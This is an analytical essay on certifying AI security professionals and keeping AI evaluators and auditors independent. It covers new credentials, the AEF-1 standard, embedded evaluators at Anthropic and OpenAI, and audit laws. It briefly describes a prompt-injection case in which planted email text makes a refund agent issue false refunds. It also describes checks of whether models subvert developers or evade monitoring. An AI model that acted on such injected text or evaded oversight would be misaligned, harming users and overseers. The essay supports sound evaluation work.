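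Opponents reply that the knowledge changes too fast. The National Research Council warned that a standard may be out of date by the time people agree on it (obsolescence), and that people may stop learning once they have passed (ossification). Suppose an exam takes 18 months to design and its certification lasts three years. If 30% of the material goes out of date each year, about 59% would still be current when the first candidates sit the exam, and about 20% when their certifications expire. If only 5% goes out of date each year, about 79% would still be current when the certifications expire. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why the committee advised examiners to concentrate on fundamentals, which change more slowly.

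AI security has some fundamentals. Examiners could ask candidates to calculate how many attempts it takes to detect an attack that succeeds 5% of the time, or to explain why an assistant is dangerous if it can read private data and strangers' emails and also send messages. Questions like these should stay relevant longer than a list of this year's jailbreaks. But there may not yet be enough fundamentals to define an occupation, and the occupation itself may not last. Medicine and law took decades to develop, and the committee wondered whether cybersecurity would still exist in its current form after that long. The question is even harder to answer for AI security.

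Credentials could also exclude useful people. Only one team in Anthropic's open jailbreak challenge passed every level with a universal jailbreak. If an entry requirement had excluded that team, Anthropic would have missed its most important result. This is a strong reason to keep bounties and reporting channels open to everyone, but it doesn't rule out credentials for paid work. A hospital, for example, can accept reports of a faulty machine from anyone and still require a qualified engineer to certify the repair.

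Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Once a certificate exists, a purchasing department can demand it and stop reading the test reports. The developer gets a document to show regulators, the testing firm gets the contract, and neither has much reason to ask whether the testers found anything. Practical exams, published samples of a firm's work, and a second team to repeat some of the tests would help.

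### The case for and against licensing

Licensing would go further than certification, because it would make some work illegal for anyone without a licence. The National Research Council thought it was too early for this in cybersecurity. A licensed civil engineer can state with some certainty that a bridge will stand under given conditions, but nobody could make an equivalent statement about the security of software. The Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing software engineers, while the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was more receptive. In 2013, only Texas recognised professional software engineers.

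The comparison with bridges applies even more clearly to AI, because a tester can't promise that the next method of attack won't work, however many have failed. But the comparison sets a high bar, since governments license doctors, who can't promise that a patient will recover either. Medicine has broad agreement on the minimum a competent doctor should do, so a regulator can tell bad luck from negligence. AI security has no such agreement about red-teaming, and until it does, a licensing board would have little basis for deciding whom to punish.

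A licence would also have to cover only particular work. If the law required anyone looking for jailbreaks to have one, honest finders would stop reporting them and criminals would carry on. Singapore's rule is much narrower because it concerns the sale of security services. A similar rule for AI could cover firms whose test results a hospital or regulator relies on, and leave everyone free to report a flaw. Even that would reduce the supply of testers. If only 10 of 40 capable firms obtained licences in the first year, developers might wait months for a test or release their models without one.

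The leaders of the 2013 committee preferred to encourage credentials before requiring them. Voluntary certification lets employers compare certified and uncertified testers on real work, and examiners can correct a bad syllabus before it has barred anyone from the work. It does little about dangerous testers, because nobody can ban them. But the committee's workshops produced no examples of ethical violations causing trouble in cybersecurity. In AI security, the better-documented problems are inconsistent methods and slow responses from developers, and licensing testers would not make developers respond faster.

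## What AI security certificates attest

Several organisations have begun selling AI security certificates since 2025. An employer who sees one on a CV needs to know what the holder did to get it. The holder may have recalled facts in an exam, carried out a practical task, proved relevant experience, or promised to behave ethically.

Exam results, experience and promises about conduct are worth different amounts to an employer. A candidate who can pick the right definition of prompt injection from four options may be unable to find a prompt injection vulnerability in a working product. Experience helps most if it was in similar work. A promise matters only if the issuer can withdraw the credential from people who break it.

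The CISSP, for example, has requirements for knowledge, experience and conduct. According to ISC2's *CISSP Certification Exam Outline Summary*, candidates answer 100 to 150 questions in up to three hours and need five years' full-time work in at least two of the exam's eight subject areas. A degree or another approved credential can replace one of those years. Someone who passes the exam without the experience becomes an Associate of ISC2 and has six years to gain it.

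### The new credentials

ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security managers, launched its Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) certification in August 2025, according to Tech Jack Solutions. CompTIA, which certifies IT workers, lists 17 February 2026 as the launch date for its SecAI+ exam. OffSec, which trains penetration testers, set 31 March 2026 as the launch date for its AI red-teaming course and exam, OSAI+.

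GIAC has two new certifications in securing AI. It planned to put the first, AI Platform Security (GAIPS), on general sale on 28 July 2026. It sells the second, AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT), only with a related course until general sale begins on 9 February 2027.

Some of the prices below come from exam-preparation sites, so buyers should check them. These sources are Open Exam Prep's *100+ Free AAISM Practice Questions* for AAISM, Meridian Labs' *SecAI+ Study Guide* for SecAI+ and Coursera's *What Is GIAC Certification?* for GIAC.

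| Credential | Needed beforehand | Exam | Renewal | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAISM | CISM or CISSP | 90 questions | 10 hours of AI education a year | $459 for members, plus $50 to apply |
| SecAI+ | Nothing; experience recommended | Up to 60 questions in 60 minutes, some of them practical | Not given on the exam page | About $425 |
| GAIPS | No experience rule given | Multiple choice and practical tasks, 2 hours in the trial version | Every four years | $999 |
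| GAIPT | A related course, until February 2027 | Includes practical tasks | Every four years | $999 |
| OSAI+ | Nothing; experience expected | 24-hour practical, then 24 hours to submit a report | Every three years | From $1,749, with the course |

The issuers' pages for these credentials don't give the number of holders. ISC2 (2026) counts more than 265,000 members and associates, but that figure includes everyone who holds any of its certifications or is working towards one.

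AAISM is a qualification for managers. ISACA divides the exam into governance (31%), risk management (31%) and technologies and controls (38%), and lists 22 tasks that holders should be able to support. These include writing policies, checking AI suppliers, handling incidents, and designing and implementing testing and vulnerability management, but ISACA gives attacks on models no separate weight in the exam.

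ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?* requires applicants to hold an active CISM (Certified Information Security Manager) or CISSP. AAISM holders must also follow a code of ethics. Renewal requires ten hours of continuing education on AI each year, but this may add little extra study. ISACA's *How to get AAISM certified* allows those hours to count towards the 120 that holders of ISACA's general certifications must already complete every three years. A CISM holder could therefore keep AAISM by spending a quarter of her existing hours on AI courses.

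Both of GIAC's new exams include practical tasks on virtual machines. GIAC's *GAIPS Beta FAQs* says that GAIPS is based on the objectives of a particular SANS course. This makes the exam easy to prepare for, but it also means that a pass is partly evidence that the holder learned what SANS teaches. Holders can renew by collecting 36 education credits, which is easier to fit around a job, or by retaking the exam, which is the only option that checks whether they still have the skill.

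OffSec's exam has the most practical work. Candidates have 24 hours to break into a simulated company network with eight scored targets. Each machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points, each machine with a conventional weakness 10, and the server that controls the network 5. For the total to come to 100, five machines must have AI weaknesses and two conventional ones, so 75 points depend on attacking AI. The pass mark is also 75, so a candidate who earned all 25 other points would still need points from at least four of the five AI machines.

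Candidates then have to document their attacks well enough for a competent reader to repeat them, or lose points. This is useful evidence for an employer, because a developer can do little with a report it can't reproduce. Everyone who passes the exam gets two credentials. OSAI+ expires after three years unless the holder completes further education, but OSAI never expires, so an employer who sees it on a CV in 2036 could be looking at a ten-year-old result.

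### Securing AI or using it

Several of these syllabuses cover both protecting an AI system from attack and using AI to do ordinary security work faster. These are different skills, and a person could be excellent at using a chatbot to sort alerts without knowing how to stop an attacker from hijacking it.

CompTIA (2025) most clearly separates securing AI systems, which makes up 40% of the SecAI+ exam, from AI-assisted security, which makes up 24%. Basic concepts and governance make up the rest. The part on securing AI systems has six objectives, including access controls, data security and monitoring. For one of them, candidates analyse evidence of an attack and suggest ways to limit it. If all six had equal weight, this objective would account for about 7% of the exam, or four questions out of 60.

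That objective lists 21 kinds of attack, including prompt injection, jailbreaking and model theft. It also lists hallucinations and overreliance, which can occur without an attacker, so a candidate who memorised the list might send such a problem to the wrong team.

GIAC has separate exams for the two skills, but their names are easy to confuse. An AI Penetration Tester attacks AI systems, while an Offensive AI Analyst uses AI to attack ordinary targets. The Offensive AI Analyst exam covers subjects such as AI-written phishing emails and automated searches for vulnerabilities. GIAC's *Find a Certification* labels this exam, GAIPS and an exam on security automation "AI-Focused". A hospital that wanted someone to test its chatbot could easily hire the wrong specialist.

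OffSec tests both skills at once. It encourages candidates to use AI at every stage of the exam and warns that those who don't will probably find it extremely challenging. This is realistic, since testers will have the same tools at work. But a pass reflects the candidate's skill and her AI tools together, and if the tools improve faster than OffSec makes the exam harder, her own skill will matter less to the result.

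### A specialist credential or more AI in the general ones

ISC2 chose to put AI into its existing exams. In April 2026, it published guidance showing where AI topics fit into all nine of its certifications, across more than 50 subject areas. It said it was including AI across the CISSP's eight areas "rather than treating AI as a siloed topic". In the area on access, for example, candidates should know how to restrict what an AI agent can reach and how to use AI to spot suspicious logins.

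The guidance covers AI in much more detail than the syllabus it is based on. That syllabus, the CISSP outline, dates from April 2024 and mentions AI twice, once as a topic for staff awareness training and once in a list of tools for detecting attacks. Neither mention concerns attacks on models. The guidance includes testing how well models resist attack, whereas the outline has general headings such as penetration testing and code review. ISC2 can fairly argue that those headings also cover AI systems, but candidates can't tell from them how much AI to expect. One candidate, posting on ISC2's forum as stephennoel, asked whether the syllabus and study guides would change.

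ISC2 updates each exam over a three-year cycle, so some exams will add AI content sooner than others. The outline for its entry-level exam, Certified in Cybersecurity, took effect on 1 September 2026, and ISC2 says it includes basic AI concepts in all five subject areas.

Putting AI into general exams assumes that AI security is mostly ordinary security applied to a new kind of system. The assumption is reasonable. EchoLeak, for instance, could expose company files because Copilot could read both a stranger's email and confidential documents, and restricting what a program can access is an old security principle. Many ordinary security staff will also have to look after AI products, whether or not they consider themselves specialists.

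The drawback is that an employer can't see a CISSP candidate's AI result separately. A candidate who did badly on the AI questions could make up the marks elsewhere and receive the same CISSP as everyone else, whereas someone who did equally badly on OffSec's AI targets would fail.

ISACA and CompTIA treat AI security more like a medical specialism, which doctors take up after general training, than a separate discipline. ISACA describes AAISM as a supplement to the CISM and CISSP, and CompTIA calls SecAI+ part of an "expansion series". Offering a specialist credential still implies that there is enough distinct knowledge to examine.

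AAISM requires a general security credential, which suits experienced security staff better than the machine-learning researchers who developed many of the attacks. A researcher who had spent ten years fooling image classifiers couldn't get AAISM without first obtaining such a credential. ISACA has a reason for the rule, since a manager who understands models but not incident response could make serious mistakes. But an employer who insists on AAISM will exclude some of the people who know most about attacks on models. Those researchers can take SecAI+ or OSAI+ instead.

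### Who could judge a fix?

Suppose a shop's AI agent answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. A researcher reports that, in 12 of 60 attempts, text planted in an email made the agent refund orders that nobody had returned. The supplier adjusts a filter, tries the reported text 20 times, sees no refunds and declares the problem fixed. Someone at the shop then has to decide whether to believe the supplier.

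The filter has probably had some effect, but 20 failures are still compatible with a success rate of almost 14%, and all the attempts used the same wording. The reviewer should ask for more attempts with different wordings, and for a test of honest refund requests. She should also ask whether a person could approve each refund, which would help against wordings that nobody has tried yet.

SecAI+ covers part of this. Its objectives include testing and validating guardrails, and limiting what an AI system is allowed to do. The shop needs regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change, but this appears only in a list of tasks that candidates should know how to automate with AI. CompTIA cautions that its lists are not exhaustive, so the exam may go further.

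An AAISM holder should know that an organisation needs a testing process and somebody responsible for it. A CISSP holder should know how to report the results, since the exam outline covers remediation, exceptions and ethical disclosure. Holders of either certificate might still accept 20 failed attacks as proof that a system is secure.

GAIPT and OSAI+ would be better preparation for finding new ways past the filter. GAIPT covers prompt injection and attacks on agents. But candidates in an exam on attacking systems earn credit for succeeding once, whereas the shop's reviewer has to decide what a series of failed attempts means. None of the published syllabuses covers how many attempts are enough. The best preparation for the reviewer would probably be one of the practical courses plus some basic statistics.

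An employer could test for the skill directly by giving applicants two repaired versions of an agent and asking which repair they would accept and why. One version has a filter that blocks only the reported wording, and the other requires human approval for refunds.

### AI security jobs in skill frameworks

Skill frameworks describe jobs by their tasks and required skills. Employers and governments use them to write job adverts and choose training. The frameworks could also help an employer decide which certificate fits a vacancy, if they described AI security jobs precisely enough.

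CompTIA expects SecAI+ candidates to know ten AI-related roles, including AI security architect, AI risk analyst and AI auditor. The list does not include a red-teaming role.

*COASP vs OSAI+ (AI-300)*, by the training company Securium Academy, matches COASP, a certificate from EC-Council that competes with OSAI+, to three US government job roles. One is the Defense Department's AI test and evaluation specialist. The other two, threat analysis and vulnerability analysis, come from NICE, the US framework for cybersecurity jobs, and neither title mentions AI. The matches show only that the course and the jobs have subjects in common, not that the government has checked whether COASP holders can do the jobs.

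The entry for Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) in O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, lists the certification as not requiring more than two years' work experience. AAISM itself doesn't set a longer requirement, but anyone who qualifies through the CISSP must have at least four years' experience. An employer relying on the entry could think that a beginner could get a credential meant for experienced managers.

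### Do certificates predict better work?

The issuers mostly offer evidence that their exams cover relevant subjects. ISC2 analyses the tasks that security staff perform and updates its exams to match, and CompTIA uses expert workshops and an industry survey. These methods help keep irrelevant questions out. But when practitioners haven't agreed on how to red-team a model, asking them what they do may only put their current habits into the exam.

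The issuers' claims about careers are weaker. ISC2 says its certifications and courses will help people advance, but it gives no figures in its announcement. ISACA began its announcement of AAISM with a survey in which 95% of professionals worried that criminals would exploit generative AI. The survey isn't evidence that AAISM holders protect their employers any better, though it may be a reason to train people.

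ISACA doesn't publish a pass rate for its AAISM exam, according to Open Exam Prep. Tech Jack Solutions displays a 94% pass rate beside its AAISM study plan, but this figure deserves little trust because the company also lists four exam domains when there are three. Without a reliable pass rate, an employer can't tell how selective the exam is.

Comparing AAISM holders' salaries with the average security worker's would also mislead, because holders already have a CISM or CISSP and would probably earn more even if the new certificate had no effect on pay. A fairer study would compare people who narrowly passed the exam with people who narrowly failed. The two groups should have almost the same ability, so a difference in pay a year later would mostly be due to the certificate. That difference would show that employers value the certificate, but not that they are right to value it.

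Fewer breaches at companies that hire certified staff would be more convincing evidence, but much harder to get. If 10% of companies suffered a serious breach each year and hiring certified staff cut that to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. They would also have to account for other security spending, which may be higher at companies that pay for certificates. The AI certificates SecAI+ and OSAI+ both date from 2026, so no one can have followed their holders for long.

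Testing performance directly would be cheaper. Researchers could ask certified and uncertified people with similar experience which of 20 repairs to AI agents worked, when only half did, and count how many repairs each group judged correctly.

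## Who may evaluate and audit AI systems

A certificate describes one person's skills, but hospitals and regulators usually rely on a report from an organisation. A skilled tester can still sign a misleading report if her employer lets the developer choose the tests or delete the conclusions.

An evaluation measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves, for example by counting how often planted text hijacks an email assistant. An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, such as its promise to test every new version before release. Accreditation means a recognised body has confirmed that an evaluator or auditor is competent to do a particular kind of work.

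### What independence requires

An independent evaluator needs enough access to find serious problems, a free choice of methods, payment that doesn't depend on the result, and freedom to publish. Lacking any one of these can undermine even a competent evaluator's work. In the Hugging Face investigation, for instance, OpenAI chose the period that METR and Redwood Research could examine, and that period didn't include the earlier warnings.

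These conditions also conflict. Developers usually give access to unreleased models only to evaluators who promise confidentiality, which limits what those evaluators can publish. A developer can also decline to invite evaluators back, so an evaluator who takes no money from the developer may still soften a report to keep access.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to settle some of these conflicts. Under its conditions, developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. Developers could redact reports to protect security, privacy or intellectual property, but only through a time-limited process. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and have funding that will continue after an unflattering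 report.

### The AEF-1 standard

The Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, also has a written standard, AEF-1, with a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds gaps in most of the standard's rules on independence. The table lists the paper's main objections. It also includes a limit on the disclosure rule, taken from Transluce's own policy.

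| AEF-1 rule | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, control | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by one of the developer's competitors |
| 2.4, conflicts of interest | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts | Conflicts that no checklist question mentions |
| 2.4(3), ownership | The evaluator discloses shares that a competitor holds in it | Stakes that the evaluator's donors hold in AI companies |
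| 2.4(5), employment | The evaluator states whether its staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |
| 5.4, disclosure policy | The evaluator publishes and follows a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities covered by a secrecy agreement |

Rule 5.4 gives evaluators much the same duty as other finders. Transluce wrote its disclosure policy to be consistent with the rule, though the policy treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently. When an evaluation is under a binding non-disclosure agreement, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. So the evaluators with the deepest access may be the least free to follow their own disclosure policies. Transluce may also withhold advance notice from developers that offer no safe harbour or have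 retaliated against researchers, which gives developers a reason to treat outside researchers better.

The Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as early adopters. Transluce's head of governance chairs the Forum, so Transluce's adoption is weak evidence of wider support.

Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still, accurately, "No". He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have volunteered the information. A less scrupulous evaluator could have left it out and still completed the checklist truthfully, although the general duty to disclose conflicts should have covered it.

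Other fields have stricter rules. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and evaluators could easily answer a similar question. Banning everyone with a recent tie would be harder, because many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them. American heart associations compromise when they write treatment guidelines by letting panellists with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator who had recently left OpenAI could similarly help design tests of its models without deciding what the report concludes.

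### Evaluators inside the companies

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The companies choose the evaluators. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to.

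Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to embed evaluators, which means letting outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

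An Arabic news report, Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, describes Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator. Only METR is in the top tier, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can ask it to remove specified information, such as sensitive customer data, and METR can tell readers that it has done so. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without permission. The lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Because evaluators have such different amounts of freedom, readers need to know an evaluator's tier before deciding how much to trust a favourable report.

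Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude. Unless that has changed, Accenture does not seem to meet the Forum's condition that evaluators do no other significant business with the developer.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. This is useful work, but closer to consulting than to an audit. Bak-Coleman adds that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls the firm, but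 AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

Apollo's assignment is the most like an audit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. At OpenAI it will examine four:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
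- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes the terms under which six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can't report the outage, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

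thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The terms support that reading, since OpenAI grants access according to what it thinks each assessment needs.

Access to staff is also less useful to evaluators if staff are afraid to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

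METR has generally declined payment from developers for its evaluations and relied on donations. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Bak-Coleman objects that donors can hold stakes in AI companies. All these arrangements are private agreements, so no regulator can bar an evaluator for writing a dishonest report or protect one who loses access because of an honest report.

### Auditor registries and audit laws

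California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, creates a public penalty for dishonest auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. Auditors pay an annual fee and give the audited company their report, with a signed statement that they followed the law. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

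Registration is a licence in that unregistered work is illegal, but the digest lists no exam or other proof of skill. An incompetent firm could presumably register by supplying the right information. The state will publish information about the auditors, but the digest lists no duty to publish their findings.

The law's reach depends on how it defines a "covered" audit. The California Assembly's analysis of the 2025 version defined it as an audit that a state statute requires an independent third party to carry out. If the enacted law keeps that definition, METR's voluntary work at Anthropic falls outside it, and the registry's effect will depend on which audits state statutes require.

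Legislators also weakened the rules on changing jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version bars them from discussing a job with the company during the audit, but they could accept an offer the day after finishing. It also disqualifies auditors with an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. In a covered audit, the job talks that AEF-1's checklist leaves out would be illegal.

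Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence in some injury lawsuits. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have encouraged them to choose the most lenient certifier, unless the Attorney General withdrew the designation from organisations that were too lenient.

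Illinois's SB 315 is creating the demand for audits that California's registry lacks. It provides for annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, a year before California has to open its registry.

The British government has so far preferred to develop the occupation before regulating it. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), it planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who check AI systems. These could later support professional certification or registration. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. This approach avoids setting an exam before practitioners agree on what to test, but careless firms can keep selling their services in the meantime.

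### Payment-card assessors

In information security, companies have long hired the firms that audit them. Shops and payment firms that handle card details must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Large ones commonly hire a Qualified Security Assessor, a company approved by the card industry's standards council, to confirm that they comply. The council trains assessors, reviews their work and can withdraw its approval. But the audited company chooses and pays the assessor, and can pick a different one the next year.

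The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Later that year, criminals stole the details of about 40 million cards from it. Heartland Payment Systems had also passed before a breach that exposed roughly 130 million cards. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

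That may have been true, since a network can change the day after an assessor leaves. But if investigators always find non-compliance after a breach, customers can't learn much from a certificate issued before one, because either the assessors missed problems or the companies soon fell out of compliance.

These famous failures don't show that the scheme is useless, because nobody hears about the breaches it prevented. They also don't prove that assessors were lenient to keep clients. Testing that would require changing who hires and pays the assessors and comparing the results.

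### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors for misconduct, but each plant chose its own auditor and paid for the report.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes a two-year trial with 473 plants. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system and left the rest in the old one. In the new system:

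- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technical staff took the same measurements again at a random sample of plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

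This is much better evidence than the card breaches because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. But the new system combined several changes, so the overall result doesn't show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements.

### Would the same reforms work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* (2025) proposed that leading developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle funding and accreditation. This seems safer because the Frontier Model Forum belongs to the companies under evaluation. If those companies controlled the fund, an evaluator would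 have to worry about offending all of them.

Random assignment needs a larger supply of qualified evaluation teams, even though the workload is small. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will take 24 person-months, so repeating it each year at all six companies that signed the accord would need only 12 full-time people. But if only three teams were qualified and one had a conflict of interest, two would be left to choose from. The developer would soon know both and might later employ their staff. California's auditors could face the same problem in 2029 if few firms register.

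Repeat measurements would be the hardest part to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney, use the same method and compare the result with a legal limit. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent. According to UK AISI, participants in an international discussion noted that evaluations do not always measure risk, and did not settle which measures evaluators should prioritise.

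Suppose one team reports that 2 of 100 attacks on a model succeeded, and a second team succeeds with 15 of 100 on the same frozen version. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, but the first team may have been honest and less skilled, or the two may have chosen different attacks. Punishing the first team for inaccuracy would encourage evaluators to run simple tests that anyone can repeat, even though the most valuable finding might be an attack that only one team could discover.

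Repeat checks could therefore start with standardised tests. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives third-party evaluators shared guidance for automated evaluations. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. A second team could rerun a random sample of the automated evaluations and compare the scores. For open-ended attacks, the second team could instead read the first team's logs and judge whether the first team had made a serious attempt.

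The size of the Gujarat effect probably won't transfer either. Many auditors there reported numbers they must have known were false, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators do this. If the evaluators' main problem is weak methods or too little access, paying them differently won't fix it. The Gujarat plants also had to meet a legal limit, and a regulator could penalise them. An AI developer that receives a bad report under the White House accord can still release its model, so a more honest report might change less than it did in Gujarat.
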